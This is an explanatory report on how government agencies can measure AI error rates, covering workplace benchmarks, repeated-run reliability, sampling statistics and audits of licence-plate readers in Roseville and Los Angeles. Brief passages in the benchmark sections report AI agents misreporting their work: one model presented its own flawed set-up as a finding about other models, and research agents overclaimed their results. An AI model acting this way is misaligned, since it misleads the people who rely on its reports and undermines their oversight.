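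It is less clear what the result means for a buyer. Rystrøm and colleagues studied how people build benchmarks and did not compare any score with performance in an office. They describe the size of the gap between benchmark scores and office performance as unknown. The cost criterion seems the least important, because an agency can learn the cost by running the system for a week. Fairness is a more serious omission. An average of 95% could combine 97% for native speakers with 60% for a small group who need an interpreter, and that difference can put an agency in breach of the law. MAPS, a benchmark that Rystrøm and colleagues praise, reports results in 11 languages, and this kind of breakdown would reveal such a difference. They also accept that a general benchmark can be useful to government, for instance one that tests whether a model keeps to a required document format.

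The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has directly tested AI models on one kind of public-sector work, answering questions about public services. Its benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, published in early 2026, has more than 22,000 questions generated from pages of GOV.UK, the British government's website, so each answer can be checked against an official text. The institute found that models seldom declined to answer, even when they lacked the information to do so, and that telling them to be brief made them less accurate. The models included small ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024, so the scores do not show how well today's leading models would perform. The benchmark also has a weakness that testing newer models would not fix. Its questions tend to use the official page's own terms, whereas a real claimant often does not know the name of the benefit and leaves out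 the fact that decides the case.

### Epoch AI's comparison of rank and real work

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of capability, and in the autumn of 2026 it compared that index with how well models did office work. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching data centres and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart). Staff marked the output by hand against the standard they apply to colleagues, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

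The leaders in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because models may have earned their marks on the easier items. Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

One of the errors should worry anyone who plans to use a model for analysis. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The numbers in such a report would all be accurate, but a reader who did not check the set-up would still draw a false conclusion.

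Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. On the graded work, however, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, no better than its predecessor in October.

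There were also good results. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. The best model score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, which is fast if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. This slightly weakens the headline result, because removing tasks that AI can do leaves a larger share of tasks it cannot.

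Epoch's test covered eleven tasks at one research group, with a single attempt at each, which is too little to settle how any model would do in a benefits office. Models might do better at casework because it has written rules and a fixed format, and they did best in the test on well-defined tasks. But casework also involves untidy evidence and judgement, where they did worst. More generally, a model's rank on combined benchmarks only loosely predicts its performance on a particular job. The index itself hides differences between kinds of work. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics but trailed it in software engineering.

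The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, uses an even stricter pass mark. In its Remote Labor Index, human evaluators judge whether an AI's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as the work of the professional a client paid to do it. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects when the index began. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Many of the projects involve animation, architecture or audio, which have little to do with government. But the figures illustrate how a model can be far ahead of all earlier ones and still fail at most of the paid work it is tested on.

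### Running the same task again

The models Epoch tested had one attempt at each task, and most benchmarks work similarly. To find out whether a model would succeed again on the same task, a tester has to run each task several times and count the tasks on which the model succeeds every time.

If a system succeeds on a given task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, it succeeds on all *k* attempts with probability *p*^*k*. The benchmark's all-*k* score is the average of *p*^*k* over the tasks. Best-of-several scoring requires only one success in *k* attempts, so it averages 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

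The usual single average can be 90% for two systems that perform very differently when every task is run eight times. System A always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest, so its all-eight score is still 90%. System B has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, so its all-eight score is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Under best-of-eight scoring, B would get almost 100% and A would stay at 90%. Any system that averages 90% will have an all-eight score between 43% and 90%, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks.

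A and B can have the same error rate but spread their errors differently across people. Suppose a benefits office uses each system to review its claimants once a month for eight months, and both get a tenth of all reviews wrong. With A, the same tenth of claimants get a wrong decision every month, and the rest never do. With B, 57% of claimants get at least one wrong decision, but very few get many.

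Whether A or B is worse depends on what the office can do about the failures. A's failures may have a common cause, such as documents in a foreign language, and if staff find it, they can handle those cases themselves. Until they do, one group of people bears the whole burden, and running a case again gives the same wrong result. B's failures have no pattern. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that mitigation can be targeted at fixed failures but not at unpredictable ones.

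That is a little too pessimistic about B, because if the question has a yes-or-no answer, the office can run B three times and take the majority, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Majority voting does nothing for A. It also triples the cost, does not work well for long summaries that all differ in wording, and cannot help if the system has already sent a letter or stopped a payment. Real systems are mixtures of A and B, and their attempts are rarely quite independent.

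Five runs of a single important task can expose gross unreliability but cannot establish the high reliability that an agency would want. A system with a 90% chance of passing each attempt would pass all five 59% of the time, and even one with a 55% chance would do so about once in twenty times. Five runs per task are more informative when a tester pools the results of many tasks.

### What the Princeton group measured

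The most systematic repeated tests come from a group at Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people. A nuclear reactor's protection system, as AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* explains, must respond in the same way every time conditions call for a shutdown; a good average is no use. The group divides reliability into four dimensions:

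- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- *Robustness* is whether it copes when conditions change, for instance when a database fails to respond or a user words the request differently.
- *Predictability* is whether the agent knows when it is likely to be wrong, which the group measures by comparing its stated confidence with its results.
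- *Safety* here means how often the agent breaks set rules and how much harm follows when it does.

In March 2026 the group sent the US standards agency a comment summarising its tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The group ran each task five times, and also reworded requests, rearranged data and made tools fail on purpose, in more than 500 benchmark runs altogether. Agents often coped well with real technical faults but had trouble with trivial changes in wording. In a government agency, two caseworkers who asked the same question about a claimant in different words could therefore get different answers.

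Most agents also could not distinguish the tasks they would get right from those they would fail. A common plan for government use is to let the system handle easy cases and pass hard ones to a person, but this fails if the system cannot identify the hard cases. Newer agents have shown a similar weakness in research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as a recent human one. The best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and according to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise".

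The most common serious failure in a simulated customer-service job was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The accuracy score counted these errors the same as harmless ones, and the group found them only by having a language model audit the full records of what the agents had done. This is perhaps the study's most relevant result for a benefits agency, which mostly handles payments.

Some of the customer-service benchmark's official answers were wrong, so agents that were rightly confident looked overconfident. When the group removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected a mistake in how an earlier version of their paper calculated consistency, so consistency figures from before and after the correction are not comparable.

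### Whether newer models are also more reliable

Developers can reply that their newer models are both more capable and more reliable, so tests of older ones are a poor guide to what an agency would buy today. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reported that the model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time. It also reported that actions outside the scope of the task fell from 48% to 0% in one of the company's tests. This reported gain in reliability is welcome, but how much it proves depends on the number of trials. With no failures in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

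Independent users have also noticed an improvement. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, thinks it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that the remaining unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He based this on his own use of the model, without an error count, but his description fits the reports that stronger models' failures are harder to notice.

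The developers also have a mathematical point in their favour. As a system's average score on a fixed set of tasks approaches 100%, its rate of repeated success must too. A system that averages 98% must succeed eight times in a row at least 85% of the time, however its failures are spread across the tasks. Benchmark makers keep moving to harder tasks, but routine work such as a housing-benefit form stays about as hard from year to year, so greater capability should eventually make systems more consistent at it.

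The Princeton data only partly support the reply. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents, also reports that recent gains in capability have "yielded only small improvements in reliability".

Princeton University's *Agent* pages list scores from 0 to 1 for each model's predictability and robustness. The page for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, gives predictability scores between 0.64 and 0.75 and robustness scores between 0.72 and 0.94, depending on the benchmark. The page for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gives 0.80 and 0.84 for predictability and 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness. The newer model scores higher on both dimensions on every benchmark listed. Some of the improvement in predictability may come automatically from higher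 accuracy, because a model that is always confident looks better calibrated when it is right more often.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on one benchmark, where its accuracy was 79.5%, but only 0.61 on the other, where its accuracy was 62.8%. Its overall reliability on the second benchmark was still 0.79, because that figure is roughly the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and its high robustness raised the average. An agency might not accept that trade-off, because robustness to database failures does not help a claimant whose case gets a different result when the system is run again.

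OpenAI has also since replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's tests of those models allowed only one attempt per task, so they cannot measure consistency. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study from the evaluation group METR, that measuring the newest models is becoming harder. The latest models may well be more reliable, as their developers claim, and very likely are on routine, well-defined work. But there is much less public evidence that they are more reliable than that they are more capable.

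An agency can test a system itself without waiting for better public evidence. It can take a few hundred closed cases with known outcomes, run each one eight times with varied wording, and have experienced staff grade the results without knowing which came from the machine. Some reformers want contracts to require such a test. It would measure how well the system handles the agency's own work, but not how often its alerts would be right in daily use, because that also depends on what share of cases contain what the system is meant to detect.

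## How error rates are measured once a system is in use

A *field error rate* is the share of real cases that a deployed system gets wrong. Whoever reports one has to state which cases they counted, because a system that decides 2% of all claims wrongly might still get 30% of its rejections wrong.

Governments increasingly require agencies to monitor AI after launch, but they give little guidance on how to measure error rates. A 2025 memorandum from the White House's budget office, OMB, set rules for *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems and have people review them periodically, "where feasible". The memorandum sets no maximum error rate and does not specify how many cases to check or how to choose them. Intelligence agencies are exempt.

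The US standards agency, NIST, held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. One participant complained that people ignored the uncertainty in their measurements. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for designing assessments of AI in real use, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and took comments until 6 October. Much of what agencies need, however, is the ordinary statistics of sampling, which auditors and medical researchers have used for decades.

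### Deciding what to count

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to read the tenancy papers in housing claims and recommend a payment. Before anyone looks at results, the office has to decide what counts as an error, including whether to count a payment that is £2 too low or a correct payment with a wrong explanation in the letter. It should probably check both the model's recommendations and the payments that went out, because comparing them shows how many mistakes staff corrected and how many they added.

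Settling the definition early prevents people from adjusting it to suit the results. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for UK public bodies, recommends writing down targets at the planning stage, such as the highest acceptable error rate.

The office also has to choose which cases to count. If the model gives no answer on 4% of claims and a wrong answer on 1% of the rest, its error rate is either 1% or about 5%, depending on whether unanswered claims count as errors. A vendor would prefer 1%, but 5% is more informative for an office that has to deal with every claim. Some uses cannot be counted because, as participants in the NIST workshops pointed out, employers often do not know which staff are using AI tools on personal devices.

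### Alerts, misses and the base rate

Many government systems look for something, such as a wanted car or a fraudulent claim, and raise an alert when they seem to find it. Each case then has one of four outcomes:

| | Thing sought is present | Thing sought is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System alerts** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **System does not alert** | Miss, or false negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

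Three rates follow from the table, each with a different denominator:

- *Precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, is TP / (TP + FP).
- The *miss rate*, the share of real cases that the system fails to flag, is FN / (TP + FN).
- The *false positive rate*, the share of cases without the thing sought that trigger an alert anyway, is FP / (FP + TN).

Precision also depends on the *base rate*, how common the thing sought is among the cases the system examines. In an invented example, a camera reads a million number plates with 95% accuracy, and 100 of them belong to wanted cars. It reads 95 of those correctly and misses five. It also misreads 5% of the other 999,900 plates, or about 50,000. One in 200 of those misreads happens to match a wanted plate, which produces about 250 false alerts.

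| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 95 | 250 | 345 |
| **No alert** | 5 | 999,650 | 999,655 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

So 72% of the alerts are wrong, although the camera is 95% accurate and its false positive rate is only 0.025%. Overall accuracy is close to useless for judging a search for something rare. The vendor could truthfully claim that the system treats 99.97% of cars correctly, since it makes only 255 mistakes in a million, but a camera that never issued an alert would score 99.99%, because it would miss only the 100 wanted cars.

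If 1,000 wanted cars passed instead of 100, and nothing else changed, the same camera would give 950 true alerts and 250 false ones, so only 21% of the alerts would be wrong. A police force therefore cannot assume that another force's precision will hold on its own roads. A better camera helps, but with 99% accuracy and the original 100 wanted cars, a third of the alerts would still be wrong. A longer wanted list also leads to more false alerts, because each misread has more chances to match a plate on the list.

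A tool with low precision can still be useful if officers check its alerts before acting. Comparing an alert with the plate on the car is quick, so 345 checks may be worthwhile to find 95 wanted cars. Low precision becomes dangerous when officers stop the driver at gunpoint before reading the plate.

### Drawing a sample and finding the right answer

The benefits office cannot recheck 200,000 claims, so it should have a computer draw a random sample. If managers or the vendor pick the cases, they may choose straightforward ones without meaning to. A random sample of 400 claims estimates the error rate with nearly the same precision whether it comes from 20,000 claims or two million.

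Small groups need extra cases. If 2% of claimants use an interpreter, a random sample of 400 will contain about eight of them, far too few to show whether the system treats them worse. The office can draw several hundred more from that group, report their error rate separately, and weight the group at its 2% share in the overall figure. Boban's framework illustrates a fairness check with a miss rate of 5% for one group and 9% for another. To have a good chance of detecting a gap that size, an auditor would need more than 600 real cases from each group.

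Next, to establish the correct decisions (the *ground truth*), an experienced caseworker should decide each sampled claim from the original papers, without seeing what the AI recommended. A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may be influenced by it, a tendency called *automation bias*, and the measured error rate will be too low. It is even better to have two caseworkers decide each claim separately and a third settle their disagreements.

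Reviewers' own mistakes limit what an audit can detect. If the system is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no decisions and the reviewer on 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 3%, three times the system's true error rate. Rechecking only the disagreements would underestimate the system's error rate because it would miss the decisions that both got wrong, so some of the agreements need to be rechecked too.

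Under OMB's rules, an agency without access to the model itself can either send its own cases to the service and observe the answers, or give test data to the vendor and receive the results. The first option seems much safer, because a vendor that holds the test data could train on it, which OMB elsewhere tells agencies to guard against.

### How many cases are enough

An office that checks 300 claims and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

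Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication from an operation. For the benefits office, 300 claims without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to 2,000 wrong payments a year.

Showing that an error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checked cases with no errors. At 20 minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work, or roughly six caseworkers for a year, and a single error would leave the claim unproven. Checking by hand can show that a system is fairly reliable, but it can rarely establish the very low error rates one would want for irreversible decisions.

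The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but 300 claims on one landlord's standard tenancy form are closer to one test repeated 300 times than to 300 separate tests.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as pessimistic and as misleading when used to compare risks. Suppose system A makes no errors in 300 cases and system B makes two. Someone who compares A's upper limit of 1% with B's observed rate of 0.67% will conclude that B is better, although B did worse. Reporting the same kind of figure for both, preferably the observed rate with its upper and lower limits, avoids this mistake.

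If an office finds 20 errors in a sample of 400 cases, its best estimate of the error rate is 5%, and the true rate probably lies between about 3% and 7.5%. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many cases.

These ranges apply only to the kind of case in the sample. NIST's *New Report* introduces a statistical guide to benchmark results. As ExecutiveGov explains, the guide separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. An office wants to know the second. Four hundred claims from last spring may poorly represent next winter's claims, even though they are a fair sample of that spring's.

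### Weighting errors by harm

A plain error rate gives a misspelt name the same weight as an error that causes someone to lose their home. Researchers at Princeton University recommended that testers also report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because safety engineers may prefer frequent harmless faults to a rare disaster. They added that 90% accuracy might be good enough for a tool that assists a person but inadequate for one that acts alone.

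One way to account for the seriousness of errors is to give each type a weight. Suppose that, over 10,000 claims, system A makes 200 errors, all misspelt names in letters. System B makes 50 errors, of which 40 are misspelt names and ten wrongly stop someone's rent money. B makes a quarter as many errors, but A scores better if a stopped payment counts for more than 16 misspelt names. Most people would set the weight well above 16, but somebody has to choose it, and the choice can change which system scores better. The office should therefore publish the number of each type of error along with any weighted score, so that others can apply their own weights.

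### What each method can and cannot find

Agencies gather evidence about errors in several ways, and most of them do not involve a random sample.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tool silently beside staff | The tool's answers on live cases before anyone relies on them | How staff behave once they see the answers |
| Auditing a random sample | The overall error rate | Rare events, unless the sample is huge |
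| Auditing alerts only | Precision | Every missed case |
| Counting complaints or successful appeals | Some errors that hurt people who objected | Errors against people who did not object, and errors in people's favour |
| Collecting incident reports | The kinds of failure that occur | How often they occur, because nobody counts the cases without incidents |

Silent running is a good way to start. The tool processes the day's real claims while staff decide them as usual without seeing its output, and reviewers later compare the tool's answers and the staff's decisions with the ground truth. This tests the tool under ordinary working conditions. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on a British scheme for testing AI medical devices, concluded that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently replicate real-world performance, and recommended designing the monitoring from the outset.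 But silent running cannot measure how well staff catch the tool's errors, because they do not see its answers.

A random audit is the best general method, but it works poorly for rare events. In the plate example, 1,000 randomly chosen plates would include about 50 misreads and probably no wanted cars. That sample would give a decent estimate of how accurately the camera reads plates, but almost no information about precision or misses. The force could measure precision by checking all 345 alerts. It could find the miss rate by putting its own cars on the wanted list and driving them past the camera 300 times. If the camera misses 5% of wanted cars, it should miss about 15 of those passes.

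Officers deal with alerts anyway, so checking them takes little extra work. But a police force that checks only alerts will never learn about the wanted cars the system missed. It may even favor the wrong change, since a tool that raises an alert only when it is very sure will usually have better precision but miss more cars.

Appeals can show the minimum error rate, but not the actual rate. If an office makes 10,000 decisions, 500 people appeal and 200 win, then at least 2% of the decisions were wrong, assuming the tribunal was right each time. The actual rate is higher, because many people with strong cases never appeal, and nobody appeals against an overpayment until the office asks for the money back. The 40% success rate among appeals doesn't apply to all decisions, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. OMB requires agencies to offer a human review or appeal where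 appropriate. This gives people a remedy, but it does not replace an audit.

Other kinds of feedback have the same problem. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and another said that incident monitoring depended heavily on what the news covered. The number of incidents also rises with use, so reported failures at the Pentagon could have multiplied after its user numbers jumped, even if the tools had not become any worse.

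Boban's framework suggests tracking the *override rate*, the share of the AI's decisions that staff reverse. A high rate is a warning that the tool is poor or that staff distrust it. A low rate could mean either that the tool is nearly always right or that staff have stopped reading the papers.

### Comparing the system with staff

An AI system with a 5% error rate is an improvement if caseworkers get 8% of the same decisions wrong. OMB rightly requires agencies to compare the expected benefit of high-impact AI with their existing processes, but an agency that has never measured its own staff's errors cannot do this. Those errors are easiest to measure during silent running, when the same reviewers can check the staff's and the system's decisions without knowing which is which. Boban warns that staff may lose skills as AI takes over their work, so a baseline measured three years after launch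 might reflect staff who are out of practice.

Staff and the AI also have to decide the same cases. If the AI takes the easy claims and staff keep the hard ones, the AI can look better than it is. In the invented figures below, 90% of the AI's claims are easy, compared with 30% of the staff's.

| | Errors on easy claims | Errors on hard claims | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 20% | 4.7% |
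| Staff | 2% | 15% | 11.1% |

Staff have a lower error rate than the AI on both kinds of claim, but their overall error rate is more than twice as high. A manager who saw only the overall rates might give the hard claims to the AI as well.

Even a fair comparison of error rates does not show whether the AI improved the service. The UK's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* treats that as a separate question that needs its own methods. A tool could make slightly more errors than staff and still leave claimants better off, for instance by cutting a four-month wait for rent money to a week. The office would need to measure waiting times and hardship to find out.

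### Measuring again after each update

A measured error rate applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) calls one-off approval weak oversight, because a small number of companies train the models and frequent updates change how they behave. The society wants organisations to have a set method for testing, before an updated model goes live, whether it is as good as the old one.

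OMB tells agencies to plan a reassessment after any "significant modification", which it defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. This is somewhat circular, because an agency often cannot know whether an update has made its last evaluation misleading until it evaluates the new version.

Statistics Austria, the country's statistical office, retrains a text-classification model every three months and produces two reports each time, according to AIML4OS's *Monitoring*. For one report, staff measure how often the new version agrees with the previous one, which takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the right answers. For the same report, they also look closely at texts that human coders find hard. For the other, they score the new version against labelled data.

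The agreement rate limits how far the error rates of the old and new versions can differ. If the old version was wrong on 5% of claims and the two versions disagree on 3%, the new version must be wrong on between 2% and 8%. To find out which is better, reviewers only need to check claims where the versions disagree. If the new version is right in 60% of a random sample of those claims and the old one in 40%, the new version's overall error rate is about 0.6 percentage points lower.

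Official statisticians are well suited to measuring error rates, but few do so routinely for AI yet. *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026), from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, found that the use of AI in producing official statistics was still limited. The regulator is updating its guidance on statistical models to cover AI.

A system can become less accurate without being modified, because the cases it handles change. A new tenancy form or a change in the benefit rules can make a once-accurate model unreliable. This is called *drift*. The Australian government's *Statement 38* requires agencies to monitor it with measures defined in advance and to test systems periodically after deployment. An office can check daily for warning signs, such as a jump in the share of claims the model rejects. Such a jump is only a reason to investigate, since more of the claims may deserve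 rejection. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), which announced the UK framework, lists monitoring for change over time among its principles.

### Secret, late and missing answers

All of these methods eventually need someone to establish the right answer. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that after deployment the right answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", and all three problems are common in high-stakes government work.

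If a benefits tribunal takes nine months to rule and the vendor updates the model every three months, each ruling applies to a version the office no longer uses. In the meantime, the office can have its own caseworkers recheck decisions blind, treat their answers as provisional, and later see how often the tribunal agreed with them. If the tribunal usually agrees, the office can rely on these rechecks between rulings.

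Error rates are harder to measure in intelligence work. A reviewer with the right clearance can check whether a summary of intercepted messages matches the messages but, as with Primer's software, not whether the summary is true. An agency can also plant invented messages with known answers among the real ones, though these test only for mistakes that somebody anticipated. Outsiders can do very little of this. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could monitor a system in a secure environment cut off from other networks.

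Sometimes an agency's own decision prevents anyone from learning whether the system was right. If fraud investigators look only at claims that a risk score flags, they can't measure how much fraud the score misses. They could also investigate a small random sample of unflagged claims, but this would put some honest people through an investigation. When a court detains a defendant, no one learns whether that person would have fled, and no court would release a random sample of the defendants it thinks likely to flee. Researchers can compare the defendants of lenient judges with those of strict ones, but this gives an estimate for groups, not for any one defendant.

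## Audits of deployed policing and benefits systems

Licence-plate readers are among the easiest government systems to audit, because anyone can compare a photograph of a plate with the number on a police list. But several news outlets have misreported one of the two best-known audits, and the other is easy to misread.

### What Flock claims for its cameras

Plate readers check each plate against what police call a *hot list* of vehicles linked to thefts, other crimes or missing people. Flock Safety, the US market leader, reads about 20 billion plates a month.

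Flock has claimed accuracy rates from 93% to 99% at various times, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town*. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) attributes to the company the claim that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public relations firm Red Banyan, lists three other figures that Flock publishes: over 98% for detecting a plate, over 96% for recognising its text and over 97% for identifying the state that issued it.

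Red Banyan interprets the 96% as a share of characters. If so, and if errors are independent, the software would read only about 75% of seven-character plates correctly. It would need to get about 99% of characters right to read 93% of plates correctly. Because 99% is also "over 96%", these claims could all be true, but Flock has not published the method or sample behind them.

Flock's website also makes a much stronger claim, that police flag only nine in a million alerts as inaccurate. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* could not verify that figure. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, chief executive Garrett Langley gave an even lower one, saying that officers question fewer than one alert in a million. He said the software estimates its confidence in each character and withholds the alert if its confidence in any of them is too low, but he would not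 disclose the threshold.

Flock has resisted outside tests. IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, says Flock blocked it from buying the cameras at full price. A Flock spokesperson dismissed IPVM's tests as indoor laboratory work, then retracted that description but still objected that a controlled test at a single point in time is a poor guide to performance. That objection has some merit, but it does not apply to a customer that checks two years of alerts from its own streets.

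### Roseville's misreads

The Roseville Police Department in northern California reviewed 1,427 alerts that Flock had sent it in 2023 and 2024 about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. Flock's software had misread the license plate in 1,011 of them (71%). Typical mistakes included reading a 9 as an 8 and a 1 as a 4.

This result is consistent with Flock's 93%, which is a share of all plates, because wanted cars are rare. It is harder to reconcile with Flock's claim about alerts. If Roseville had flagged all 1,011 misreads to Flock, and no other police force had flagged any, Flock would have had to send 112 million alerts to keep the rate at nine in a million. That is possible for a company of its size, but it is more likely that officers usually ignore wrong alerts, and that Flock's figure therefore counts complaints and misses most of the errors.

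Flock accepts that Roseville had problems but calls the installation unusual. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* reports the company's claim that the hardware was older and that the city asked for rear-facing cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends. This explanation is plausible, and it is a good reason not to apply the 71% to other cities. Roseville lists filming only the rear of vehicles among its privacy safeguards, so it may have given up some accuracy for privacy. But Flock supplied the cameras in this arrangement and has published no comparable count from a typical city. The problems also continued after the review period. Red Banyan notes that in April 2025 a Roseville supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong.

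The 1,011 misreads probably included repeated errors on the same plates. The software mistook one resident's plate for a stolen car's at least six times, and dispatchers came to know the number by heart. If a few plates produced many of the alerts, the department could eliminate much of the problem by suppressing alerts for those plates.

Roseville says that none of the plate misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Its dispatchers compare the photograph with the listed plate and ask the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. An officer must then see the plate itself and read it back to the dispatcher. The department has an interest in making this claim, but the procedure would catch most misreads. It is also practical at about ten wrong alerts a week.

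The review leaves other questions open. Supervisors complained in emails about cars the cameras had missed, but nobody calculated a miss rate. The department has not said how many plates the cameras read in all, so the 93% cannot be checked against its figures. A "correct match" in Roseville means only that the plate was the one on the list. It does not show whether the car was still stolen, which turned out to be the important question in Los Angeles.

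### Los Angeles and the out-of-date lists

Many reports treated the Los Angeles case as a repeat of the one in Roseville, but the original document does not support two of their claims. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributed the errors to Flock's cameras, and Red Banyan reported that 161 of 498 alerts were false, or about one in three.

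The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined license plate reader alerts from August and September 2025. For 161 of them, officers confirmed that the system had read the plate correctly, but further investigation found that the cars were not stolen. The inspector general attributed these errors to outdated records, for instance when a car stays on a hot list after its owner has got it back. The police department gave the same reason in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, blaming delays by other police forces and by owners. Neither the inspector general nor the department traced the 161 cases individually, so some may have had another cause, such as a typing mistake when someone first listed the car.

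The alerts behind the inspector general's figures on outcomes came from about 1,500 Axon cameras inside police cars, not from the 138 cameras Flock had on poles in the city. Axon's software lets officers record what they did about an alert. The two systems are easy to confuse because the department searches Axon's stored readings through Flock's application.

Commentators calculated the figure of one in three by adding the 161 alerts to the 337 that led officers to recover a stolen car, then dividing 161 by the total of 498. That total leaves out most of the alerts. The software sent 50,183 alerts in the two months, many of them duplicates, for 5,911 different plates. Officers took no action or recorded none for 4,575 of those plates, and nobody knows how many of those cars were really stolen. The 161 are 32% of the alerts with one of the two recorded outcomes, 2.7% of the plates, or 0.3%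 of all alerts.

None of these percentages is a sound estimate of how often the alerts were wrong. The inspector general also found 1,182 alerts for which officers had entered an action that did not match what happened. Subtracting those and the 4,575 from the 5,911 leaves 154, fewer than the 161 cars that were not stolen, so the categories must overlap. The inspector general warned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did, and recommended a standard way of recording stops that begin with an alert.

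The review gives no misread rate because it does not report how many alerts officers rejected as wrong readings. It also does not report how many of the 161 drivers officers stopped. 404 Media wrote that police pulled over all 161, all of them innocent, but the number may be lower because officers can establish that a car is not stolen by checking the records before stopping anyone. Some of these drivers may well have faced officers with guns drawn. Police used such high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, but the inspector general did not publish a count for stops of innocent drivers.

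The department's agreement with Flock expired on 11 July 2026, the day after the date of the inspector general's report, but the lapse is poor evidence about the accuracy of the plate readers. Before the agreement expired, *LAPD ending agreement with surveillance company Flock Safety* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reported that the police objected to its terms on how Flock collects and uses data. The chief of police still called plate readers "a very valuable investigative tool" (quoted in *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026)). By 23 July the department was negotiating a new contract, according to *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* (Barajas, 2026).

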